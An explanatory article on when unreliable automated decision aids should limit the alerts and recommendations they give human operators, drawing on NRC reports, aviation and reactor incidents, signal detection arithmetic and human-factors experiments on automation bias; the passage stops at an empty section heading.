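# When unreliable automated aids should limit the advice they give human operators

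## What an aid can limit: its actions, its recommendations, its information

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a human operator alerts, information or recommendations. Operators use these aids in cockpits, nuclear control rooms, hospital wards and chemical plants. Every aid depends on sensors and on assumptions about the conditions it will work in. When a sensor fails or the conditions change, the aid's output can be wrong but look much as it did before. Designers have to decide what the aid may still do to the equipment in these cases, and what it may still show the operator.

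Suppose the level sensor in a cooling-water tank drifts upward, so that the reading climbs past 80 percent while the tank stays 60 percent full. An aid that reads this sensor could open the drain valve, display the instruction "open drain valve" and wait for the operator to do it, or just show the level or sound a high-level alarm. The drift would make all of these outputs wrong, but they would not do the same harm. Opening the valve would start to empty the tank at once, and the pumps that draw on it might run dry, while a wrong reading on a screen would not affect the water until somebody acted on it.

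A tank much like this one appears in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission technical report on how deteriorating instruments and computers affect reactor crews. Such trouble is fairly common. The report cites a count of 385 events involving digital instrumentation and control at US plants over five years from 1994, or 8 percent of all event reports from that period. About a third involved the interface between the crew and the machine.

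### Four stages between the sensor and the valve

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four stages that follow the steps of human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

In the tank case, the aid acquires information by sampling the level sensor and the flow meters. It analyses the information by calculating that a tank at 80 percent, rising one point a minute, will overflow in twenty minutes. It then chooses to open the drain valve rather than close the inlet, and carries out that action by moving the valve. The degree of automation can vary somewhat independently across these four stages. For example, an aid may predict the overflow by itself but leave the choice of remedy to the operator. At the choosing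 stage, it may offer several options or only one. At the last stage, it may wait for the operator's consent or go ahead unless the operator vetoes the action.

A status display shows the state of the system ("tank level 80 percent") and leaves the choice of action to the operator, so it belongs to the stages of acquiring and analysing information. An alert is meant to draw the operator's attention to a condition. It also depends on analysis, because it needs a threshold, such as one that flags 80 percent but not 75. A recommendation is an action that the aid has chosen and the operator has yet to take. A command display presents a recommendation in the most direct way, as an instruction ("open drain valve").

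These categories overlap in practice. If the plant's written procedure gives a single response to a high-level alarm, the alarm works almost as a command, although it nominally only describes the tank. NRC similarly notes that when crews plan a response, they sometimes only select the one that goes with an alarm.

Aviation Today (2021) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had used the four stages to classify the lowest level of AI applications in its first guidance on machine learning in aircraft systems. In a 2026 paper, EASA describes a lower level, "Level 0", for AI that helps acquire and analyze information but has no direct contact with the end user and no link to decision-making. Augmentation and assistance begin at Level 1.

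The four-stage model is better at describing what machines do than at predicting how people behave. In a reply to comments by their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from real-life observations. The four stages are therefore a good way to list what a designer can switch off, but experiments and accident reports are needed to find out what operators do afterward.

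### Three ways for conditions to degrade

Conditions are degraded when the aid's inputs, its surroundings or the operator's capacity are worse than the design assumed. NRC uses the term more narrowly, for a system or component that performs less than its full intended function, including one that has failed completely. That definition covers a drifting sensor, but not an exhausted operator or an aid that works properly in a situation nobody planned for.

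Bad inputs are the simplest kind of fault. A sensor can drift, pick up noise, stick at one value or stop working, and the error then affects everything the aid computes from that sensor.

Conditions an aid was not designed for are harder to spot, because every component may be working as intended. Suppose a pipe has broken elsewhere in the plant and the tank now holds the last supply of cooling water. The rule "drain above 80 percent" is now wrong, although the level reading is right, because whoever wrote the rule did not consider a broken pipe.

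The remaining kind is the operator's capacity, which the tank's instruments do not measure. An operator with too much to do performs each task worse, and NRC notes that operators also become less vigilant when they have too little to do. Even if the aid is entirely accurate, the operator may have no attention left for its output, or may follow it without the check that the design relied on.

The distinction matters because different problems need different remedies. If the pipe has broken, removing the instruction to open the valve removes the error and leaves a correct reading on the screen. If the sensor has drifted, the operator still sees a false level after the instruction is gone. If the operator is swamped, every further message takes attention, but a correct instruction may also be most useful then.

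These conditions often arrive together, as they did at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. The type of reactor level gauge used there compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with the pressure of a column of water in a reference pipe. If the pipe loses water, the gauge reads too high. According to TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, one channel showed the water 0.45 metres above the top of the fuel at 21:30 on 11 March, and the reading then rose although nobody was injecting water. By 00:30 it had reached 1.3 metres, where TEPCO says it stayed until around 06:00. Heat had probably driven water out of the gauge's piping. When workers checked the gauge that May, they found no significant drift in the instrument itself, and TEPCO's *Correction of water level indicator (Fuel area)* (2011) put the water level at that time more than five metres below the top of the fuel.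 The gauge's electronics were sound, but it gave a false reading because conditions around it had gone far outside what it was designed for.

NRC describes a chemical plant accident in which a process upset overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the screens. Unaware of this, the operators kept moving valves while they waited for the display to respond, until the valves were fully open or fully closed. This made the upset worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

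The loss of an aid also creates work. In a simulator study of computerised emergency procedures, also in the NRC report, following the procedures took one person with the computer and three after it failed. Those crews coped, partly because the computer failed early in the scenario and partly because they were still used to paper. But a fault that spoils the advice can easily also leave the operator no time to question it.

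### From carrying on to silence

The table lists the responses available to a designer who expects degraded conditions, roughly in order of how much they take away from the operator. It pairs each with a comparable limit on the aid's actions. In the example, the high-level alarm normally sounds at 80 percent.

| Response | What the operator gets in the tank case | Comparable limit on action |
|---|---|---|
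| Carry on | Level, alarm and instruction, all as usual | None: the aid opens the valve as usual |
| Mark the output as doubtful | The same, with a label such as "level unvalidated" | The aid opens the valve only after the operator consents |
| Drop the recommendation, keep the information | Level and flows, but no instruction | The aid loses control of the valve and goes on monitoring |
| Raise the alert threshold | An alarm at 90 percent in place of 80 | The aid opens the valve only above 90 percent |
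| Fall silent with notice | A blank field and a message that the aid is off | The valve goes to manual control, with an alarm |
| Fall silent without notice | No alarm and no message, perhaps a frozen number | Automatic control stops and nothing on the panel changes |

An aid sometimes carries on after a failure because of an oversight rather than a decision. In 2005, a software problem was found at Palo Verde Unit 2, a reactor in Arizona. According to the NRC, if a certain failure had occurred, the computers that protect the reactor core would have used the last known value when they should have sent a signal to shut the reactor down.

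To mark its output as doubtful, an aid needs a way to check it. The simplest check is whether a reading is physically possible. A better one compares the reading with a second sensor, or with a value calculated from other measurements. In the tank, the level should rise at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's cross-sectional area. If the measured flows are equal but the level reading keeps rising, either a sensor is wrong or water is entering by an unmeasured route.

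In its guidance, NRC calls data invalid when they have failed such a check, and unvalidated when no check is possible, for instance because the second sensor is out of service. It asks for a clear indication in both cases but does not ask designers to remove unvalidated data, since trained operators may still find them useful in judging whether the plant is safe.

Raising the alert threshold means the aid alerts only on stronger evidence. How much this helps depends on the fault. If the sensor drifts up from 60 percent at one point a minute, an alarm set at 80 sounds falsely after 20 minutes and one set at 90 after 30, so the higher threshold delays the false alarm by ten minutes. If the tank really were filling at that rate, the higher threshold would also cut the warning before an overflow from twenty minutes to ten. Raising the threshold helps more with noise, which makes the reading jump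 briefly above and below the true level, because most of the spikes stay below 90.

The two kinds of silence can look identical on the panel except for one message, and without that message the operator doesn't know to look elsewhere. At one reactor, the main alarm panel locked up and, according to the NRC, the crew did not notice for over an hour.

Automation can also stop acting without the operators knowing. At Byron Unit 2 in Illinois, a software fault had disabled the automatic turbine runback, which quickly cuts the turbine's load when required, and the operators were unaware of it. In October 2005 the runback failed to occur and the reactor tripped (shut down). Under NRC guidance, when automation drops into manual mode, the display should alert the crew that they now have control and should either show the necessary steps or point to the procedure that contains them.

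### The operator as a filter

A designer can pick the two limits from different rows of the table. For example, an engineer who distrusts the level sensor can stop the aid from operating the drain valve but still let it display the instruction "open drain valve". This is a natural compromise because the instruction doesn't drain the tank by itself. A trained person can first compare the level with the flows, send a colleague to look at the tank, or wait a few minutes.

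The compromise depends on the operator noticing the error, and the operator may not. The drifting sensor may be the operator's only source of information about the tank. Operators learn to trust their instruments, which is usually right, but they may also trust the aid more than its accuracy warrants. An aid with a bad sensor gives the operator a mistaken picture of the situation, which makes errors harder to catch. NRC notes that an operator who understands the situation will probably catch a slip, because the plant will not respond as expected, but one who misunderstands it may take one wrong action after another, all consistent with the misunderstanding.

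Limits on advice can also block good advice. An aid that wrongly recommends draining a half-empty tank today may give the only warning of a real overflow next month, and an operator who no longer receives its recommendations or alarms would miss that warning. Because advice takes effect only through a person, whether this loss is worth accepting depends on whether operators filter out the aid's errors well enough to make the limits unnecessary.

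## How degraded inputs become wrong advice

Whether operators can filter out an aid's errors depends partly on how many errors reach them and what those errors look like. Simple probability gives an estimate of the number. What they look like depends on how the aid combines its readings, because one bad sensor can change several displayed values in ways that agree with each other.

### Hits, false alarms and the alert threshold

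Suppose an aid uses a vibration sensor to look for a worn bearing in one of the pumps that draw on the cooling-water tank. Worn bearings vibrate more than good ones on average, but vibration also varies with the pump's speed and nearby machinery. An engineer who plotted many readings from each kind of bearing would get two bell-shaped curves that partly overlap. A reading in the overlap could come from either kind.

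The aid therefore needs an alert threshold, a vibration level above which it alerts and perhaps recommends stopping the pump. In signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such decisions, an alert is a hit if the bearing is worn and a false alarm if it is sound. Silence is a miss if the bearing is worn and a correct rejection if it is sound. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define the hit rate as the share of real faults that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate as the share of fault-free cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

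Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves relative to their width. Parasuraman and Hancock give the formula in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. An aid with a 95 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate has a d′ of 1.64 − (−2.33), or 3.97. The formula holds only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which real readings may only approximate.

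### How often an alert is true

The hit and false-alarm rates are not enough to work out how likely an alert is to be true. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the fault is present at all. If p is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alerts that are true = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Suppose the bearing is worn in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 then have a fault and 99,900 do not. The aid alerts in 95 of the checks with a fault and in 1 percent of those without, which adds 999 false alerts. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts are true, or about 9 percent. Its reliability, the share of all checks in which its output is right, is about 99 percent because it correctly gives no alert in nearly all of them.

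Now suppose the sensor's mounting works loose and adds noise to the readings. Both curves widen by about a fifth, and d′ falls to 3.29. If the engineer sets the threshold to keep the hit rate at 95 percent, the false alarm rate rises to 5 percent and only about 2 percent of alerts are true. Raising the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 1 percent cuts the hit rate to about 83 percent.

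| Pump aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the noise | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| With noise, threshold unchanged | 91% | 2.7% | 3% |
| With noise, threshold lowered to keep the hits | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| With noise, threshold raised to restore false alarms | 83% | 1% | 8% |

To an operator who sees only the alerts, the last row looks almost as good as the first, but the aid now misses 17 of every 100 worn bearings instead of 5. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without restoring lost sensitivity. The loss is larger if the operator needs at least half the alerts to be true. A threshold that strict would catch about 79 percent of worn bearings with the quiet sensor and about 50 percent with the noisy one.

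Other sensor faults affect the curves differently. A constant upward offset shifts both equally, so d′ does not change. An offset of one standard deviation would raise the pump aid's false alarms from 1 to about 9 percent, but an engineer who knew its size could correct for it by raising the threshold by the same amount. If the sensor drifts, the offset keeps growing and the correction soon becomes too small. A sensor stuck at one value gives the same reading for sound and worn bearings, so d′ is zero and no threshold can separate them.

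Even with good sensors, a warning system can give mostly false alerts when the event it detects is rare. Parasuraman and Hancock calculated this for systems that warn drivers of a rear-end collision. They assumed a d′ of 5, much better than the pump aid's, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, so the system detects 99.2 percent of impending collisions. If 1 traffic event in 1,000 would lead to a collision, one alert in six is true. If 1 in 10,000 would, one alert in 50 is true.

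Parasuraman and Hancock took a more realistic base rate from a simulation by Farber and Paley, which was based on the speeds and spacing of 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a highway in Albuquerque. The simulation produced 173 crashes per million stops by the vehicle in front. At that rate, even a system with a 99.99 percent hit rate and a 0.01 percent false alarm rate would be right in only about two out of three alerts. The figure is rough, as they acknowledge, because the drivers in the data were already avoiding collisions.

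One recommended method starts from the share of true alerts that users need and works back to the threshold. For 80 percent true alerts, with a d′ of 5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the resulting threshold gives about 93 percent hits. Alerts would be more believable, but the system would miss 7 percent of impending collisions, compared with under 1 percent before.

Operators rarely know an aid's hit rate. Manzey and colleagues assume that people learn from experience roughly how often an alert is true and how often silence means there is no fault, but not the technical rates behind them. In the pump example, silence is correct more than 99.9 percent of the time in every row of the table because worn bearings are rare. An operator would soon notice that most alerts are false, but would need to see a great many worn bearings to notice that the aid had started missing more of them.

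The base rate can also change quickly. If the pump has just run dry, the chance of a damaged bearing might be 1 in 10. About 91 percent of the aid's alerts would then be true with the quiet sensor, and 68 percent with the noisy one set to keep its hit rate. So an aid whose alerts are hardly worth heeding in an ordinary week may be worth heeding in an emergency, even with a worse sensor. A designer who uses long-run averages to decide whether to silence the aid would miss this.

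### How one bad reading spreads

Each alert described so far depends on a single reading. Many values on a control-room screen are calculated from several readings, so an error in one reading can spread to the values calculated from it.

Suppose the cooling-water tank holds 100 cubic metres, so that one percentage point of level is one cubic metre, and that water flows in and out at 5 cubic metres a minute. Sensors measure the level and the outflow, and the aid calculates the inflow by adding the rise in level to the outflow. If the level sensor drifts up by one point a minute, the calculated inflow becomes 6 cubic metres a minute. The operator sees a rising level and an inflow that explains it, so a recommendation to open the drain valve would look well supported, but the two values agree only because both depend on the same faulty sensor.

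NRC uses a similar tank to show why a wrong level reading is hard to catch. Nothing on the screen gives operators a reason to doubt the reading. A separate inflow meter would give them one, because the level would appear to rise while the measured inflow and outflow stayed equal.

A calculation can also be wrong when the sensors work correctly. In June 2006, a software error at St. Lucie Unit 2, a reactor in Florida, produced a feedwater flow figure that was slightly too low. The computer used that figure to calculate the reactor's power, so the calculated power was also too low. The operator thought the reactor was below its licensed limit and raised the actual power above it.

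The NRC report on degraded instrumentation, NUREG/CR-7264, reviews several experiments on how people cope with such errors. O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025) prepared it at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC. It came out in December 2025 but updates a 2010 draft, and most of the sensor experiments it reviews date from the 1990s and 2000s.

In one of these, Moray and colleagues compared ordinary gauges with a graphic display that combined readings from 35 sensors into a single curve representing the plant's steam cycle. They showed nine scenarios to undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators. Overall, the curve helped all three groups detect and diagnose problems. When one sensor failed, however, the curve lost its physical meaning and became extremely hard to interpret, even though the plant was normal. With the gauges, people could still use the other 34 readings.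 Moray and colleagues did not separately analyse how much sensor failures hurt performance, so the experiment does not show how many more mistakes people make when the curve breaks down.

Reising and Sanderson directly tested whether people could tell sensor failures from failures of the process itself. Four groups of 11 college students ran a simulated pasteurizer. Two groups had a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. The others had an ecological display, which uses graphics to show how the parts of a process depend on one another. For each display, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with the missing values calculated from the remaining sensors.

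The students who used the ecological display with the full set of sensors did best, and those who used it with the minimal set did worst. In every group except the best one, including those with the conventional diagram, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct. The ecological display's graphics were an advantage only when they were based on enough independent measurements.

St-Cyr and Vicente studied noise rather than outright failure. In each of their first two experiments, 20 students controlled a simulated system that fed and heated two water reservoirs. Some used a plain diagram, and the others used the same diagram with added graphics showing how the system was functioning. In the first, noise varied randomly from trial to trial, and with more noise both groups took longer to reach a steady state and controlled the system less smoothly. In the second, the students completed 60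 trials with noise typical of industrial sensors, then 50 more in which the noise rose in steps to ten times that level. They slowed down as the noise rose, and those with the added graphics slowed down more.

Both experiments added noise to every sensor at once, which is unlikely in a real plant. St-Cyr's third study increased the noise on selected sensors only. The group with the plain diagram performed about as well as before, while the group with the graphics got worse and changed how it controlled the system, because the noise had distorted the shapes it relied on.

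A later experiment suggests that ecological displays can still be better than plain ones when sensors are unreliable. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) again raised the noise on selected sensors, using a newer version of the simulator. Participants with the ecological display reached their targets faster at every level of noise, and their control was more stable. This is consistent with the earlier results if the ecological display loses more performance to noise but starts from a higher level. NRC does not recommend giving up graphic displays, and prefers to look for ways to limit the effect of bad sensors on them.

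It is unclear how far these findings apply to a working control room. As NRC notes, most participants were students with little training, and the simulated systems were simple, with only a few sensors compared with the hundreds in a nuclear plant. The main exception is a study of two professional crews at Norway's Halden Reactor Project. Experienced operators know more ways to cross-check a reading, so the students' diagnosis rates are probably not good estimates of theirs. But an error can also spread in many more ways in a real plant.

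Accident records show that faulty indications can mislead professionals too. At Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois, a failed position sensor showed a relief valve as closed when it was stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening, so they were surprised when the temperature rose in the torus, a pool that condenses steam from the reactor. At Crystal River 3 in Florida, a spray valve's indicated position did not match its real position, and the operators had no direct measurement of the spray flow that would have shown the mismatch.

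### What an aid can check for itself

An aid that detects its own bad inputs can correct them, mark them as invalid or stop giving advice based on them. Each way of checking inputs relies on an assumption about how sensors fail, so it misses failures that don't fit that assumption.

A range check catches only impossible readings, such as a tank level of minus 5 percent or zero pressure while the plant is running. It misses believable errors. The drifting level sensor in the tank sets off its false alarm after 20 minutes, but its reading stays within the possible range until 40 minutes, so the wrong instruction would appear long before the check detected a fault.

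A range check may miss a frozen reading. NRC notes that when a digital system locks up, a display can stop at a normal value with no obvious sign to the operators. The value may be correct until plant conditions change. Checking for readings that do not move at all can help, but only if the reading normally varies, and the level in a well-controlled tank may vary very little.

An aid with redundant sensors can compare their readings. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, although the aid may not be able to tell which. With three, it can take the middle value or go with the majority. If each sensor independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that at least two of the three were faulty would be about 3 in a million.

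That calculation fails when the sensors share a cause of failure. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a check flight crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation bureau BEA, two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had stopped moving in level flight and stayed stuck until the end. The crew lost control while checking the protections meant to prevent a stall.

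The Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on the bureau's final report, says that the crew did not know ice had blocked the sensors. Workers had not shielded them properly while rinsing dust off the aircraft, and water had entered at least two of the three and later frozen. Australian Aviation's *Pilot error, frozen sensors behind Air NZ A320 crash* reports that the frozen sensors prevented the protections from triggering. The investigators also blamed the low altitude of the test and the crew's lack of training for such flights. Comparing sensors with each other can mislead in a case like this, because when two of three fail in the same way, the one that disagrees may be the only one working.

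Comparing the tank's level with its flows is a model-based check, which engineers call analytical redundancy. It can catch a fault that affects all the level sensors, provided that the flow meters are independent of them. It would be useless in the version of the tank where the inflow is calculated from the level, because the comparison would be circular.

The comparison also needs a tolerance. If each flow meter can be off by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, the difference between them can be off by 0.2, so the check has to accept a mismatch of 0.2 points of level a minute. A drift just below that would pass unnoticed and carry the reading from 60 percent to the alarm at 80 in a little over 100 minutes. The model may also stop matching the plant. If a pipe bursts and the tank leaks, a correct level reading will disagree with the flows, and the aid may reject the one instrument that shows the leak.

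Designers can look for some of these confusions in advance. Kim and Seong, whose method NRC describes, proposed using a plant simulator to generate the patterns of readings produced by serious accidents and by various sensor failures. Analysts then look for sensor failures whose patterns are similar enough to an accident's that operators could mistake them for one. Checking every display in a modern plant this way would take a lot of work, so NRC suggests that designers might concentrate on the displays and actions that matter most for safety.

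The system's health indicators can also be wrong. At one reactor, a power supply in the digital feedwater controls had degraded until it could no longer carry the full load, but its status light still indicated normal operation. When a second supply failed, both turbine-driven feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor tripped.

Like any other alert, a self-check can also give mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If a sensor is faulty in 1 of 1,000 checks, and the self-check detects 95 percent of faults but wrongly flags a working sensor 1 percent of the time, more than nine in ten of its warnings will be false. If the aid went silent at every warning, most of the advice it withheld would be based on good data.

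## How operators respond to advice that is often wrong

An aid cannot catch all of its own errors, so some false alerts, missed faults and wrong recommendations will reach the operator. Researchers usually study the effects by giving people a demanding main task, such as flying a simulated drone, and an aid that makes mistakes on a schedule. How people respond depends on the kind of mistake, how busy they are and how well the aid has worked before.

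### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting when an alerting aid gives an alert, and reliance, which is assuming all is well while the aid is silent. An operator who complies with the pump aid goes to the pump as soon as the bearing alert sounds, while one who relies on it ignores the vibration readings until then and does other work.

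Both terms describe behaviour without specifying its cause. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* counts this as an advantage because researchers can observe behaviour directly. An operator may obey an alert without trusting it, for example because switching to a spare pump takes little effort.

False alarms make an aid's alerts less believable, and misses make its silence less reassuring. An operator who judged both perfectly would act less readily on alerts if false alarms increased, but would still ignore the readings while the aid was silent. If misses increased instead, the same operator would check the readings more often, leaving less time for other work, but would still act on every alert at once.

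In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested these predictions on 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and reported on them. Along the way, the pilots searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects and monitored gauges for system failures, of which there were ten.

One group had no aid for the gauges, and another had a perfect aid, which sounded an alert at every failure and at no other time. The other two groups had aids that Wickens and colleagues rated as 60 percent reliable, with four errors to ten failures. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three. The pilots knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which error it tended to make, but not how often.

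| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
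| Camouflaged objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The eye movements mostly fit Meyer's distinction. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges about four seconds after an alert, as quickly as those with the perfect aid. But in quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no aid. They also found the fewest camouflaged objects, although the differences between groups on that task were not statistically significant.

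Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, nearly as long as unaided pilots took after a failure. They then spent about seven more seconds checking before responding. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so a pilot who hesitated could easily miss it. In busy periods these pilots detected 42 percent of failures, although their aid missed only one in ten.

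Busy pilots with either unreliable aid detected fewer failures than those with no aid. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot saw few failures. Both aids were also less than about 70 percent reliable, the level below which such aids stop being useful, according to an estimate that Wickens and colleagues cite.

In quiet periods, users of the false-alarm-prone aid spent about twice as much time watching the gauges as users of the perfect aid, and hardly less than pilots with no aid. This did not fit the predictions, because the aid missed few failures and its users could have watched the gauges as little as users of the perfect aid did. False alarms seemed to have reduced reliance as well as compliance.

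*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) examined this with 32 students and aids that made many more errors. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid alerted at all 40 failures and in 32 of the 40 trials without one, so 56 percent of its alerts were true and it was always right when it stayed silent. The miss-prone aid alerted at only 8 of the 40 failures but never falsely. Each aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent.

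Misses did not affect compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as a group with a perfect aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds an unaided group took to respond to the same failures.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues recorded how well the students controlled the joystick before any failure or alert in a trial. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than those with the perfect aid. They were apparently still watching the gauge, even though the aid signaled every failure.

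Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Operators can recognize a false alarm when they check it but may not notice a miss, so false alarms may do more to lower overall trust in the aid. Frequent alerts may themselves disrupt the other task. The students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert, which would be sensible with an aid that alerted in nine trials out of ten but much less so with one that alerts once a month.

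Overall, false alarms did more damage than misses. The students' own sensitivity to failures (d′) was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone one. This doesn't mean designers should always prefer misses, because the students monitored a single gauge that they could check at any time, and they knew which errors to expect. A miss would do much more harm if the operator had no other way to find the fault.

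People also vary widely around these averages. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students complete 100 short trials in which they steered with a joystick and looked for human figures in photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so checking the aid took time away from steering. The aid was right in 80 of the trials. Its alerts were correct 70 percent of the time, and its silences were correct 84 percent of the time.

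In the first quarter of the experiment, the students followed 29 percent of alerts without looking at the photographs, and by the last quarter they followed 54 percent. When the aid was silent, the share of cases in which they relied on it without checking rose from 44 to 65 percent. But few students were near the average by the end. About 15 followed more than nine in ten alerts without checking, and about as many did so for fewer than one in ten. One user can therefore check almost no alerts while another user of the same aid checks or ignores almost all of them, and a limit on advice designed for the average user may suit neither.

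### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means that an operator monitors an automated process too little because it usually works. Automation bias means that an operator relies on the aid's output instead of properly examining the evidence. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring. They found both problems in experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not eliminate complacency.

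Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Operators who rely too much on an aid make errors of omission, failing to act on a problem because the aid gave no alert. Operators who comply too much make errors of commission, following wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the method in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving circle. They also had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all.

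Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid was silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 percent), although the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

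On average, they underestimated the aid. They thought its event announcements and its instructions were each right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. Their general doubts about the aid did not lead them to check it when it was wrong.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they scored 83.0 and the unaided students 71.9, a gain of about eleven correct responses. On the remaining events, they gave about six fewer correct responses than the unaided students. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it caused but lowered the total score. However, the score counted every event equally, and in a real plant the harm from one wrong action could easily outweigh the benefit of eleven right ones.

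Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the crew-alerting display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

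Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failing to look at the other evidence only partly explains how these pilots and students behaved. They trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify its cause and order the right repair. One group worked unaided, and the other three had aids that diagnosed the fault and gave varying amounts of help with the response.

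The experimenters warned the students to check each diagnosis. The aids were right about 18 faults and then wrong about one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The three aids did not differ significantly in this respect.

Students had to click on a reading to see it, so Manzey and colleagues knew which readings each student had opened. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Requiring operators to open each reading would not have stopped these 11 students, who had already done so.

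Skitka's report also covers a test of several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Telling students in training that they must check every instruction did not help either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand and how to prevent them did reduce errors of commission. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made as many errors of omission as the others.

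### Workload, time pressure and fatigue

Degraded conditions usually give the operator more to do. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, the unreliable aids made pilots miss more failures only when the pilots were busy. In quiet periods, every group detected every failure, and pilots with an unreliable aid responded in a little over three seconds, compared with seven for unaided pilots. A designer who tested those aids only in quiet periods would have concluded that they helped.

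Workload can make both kinds of error worse. If an aid often gives false alarms, a busy operator may leave an alert unchecked for too long, as the pilots did. If the aid has nearly always been right, a busy operator has less time to find its rare errors and may accept them. So an observer who knows only that a crew is overloaded cannot predict whether the crew will follow the aid too much or too little.

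Checking advice takes time, so operators under time pressure may check less. In the life-support experiment, students carried out 98 percent of the necessary checks for simple faults, which they could confirm with two readings, and 91 percent for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system. The drop was largest among students whose aid was the most automated. The students had time to work through each fault, but an operator who has only seconds may skip many more checks. In the drone experiment, checking an alert took roughly a quarter of the 30 seconds available.

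In an experiment published in 2011, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked a similar fault-finding aid more carefully than they did during the day, but did worse on a secondary task. They may have known they were tired and compensated by concentrating on the main task. An operator in an emergency may have too many urgent tasks to do the same. By contrast, the registration of a 2025 trial of physicians using ChatGPT, reproduced by MedPath, lists fatigue and time constraints among the factors that can make automation bias worse, but the trial did not vary either.

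### Noticing that an aid has become worse

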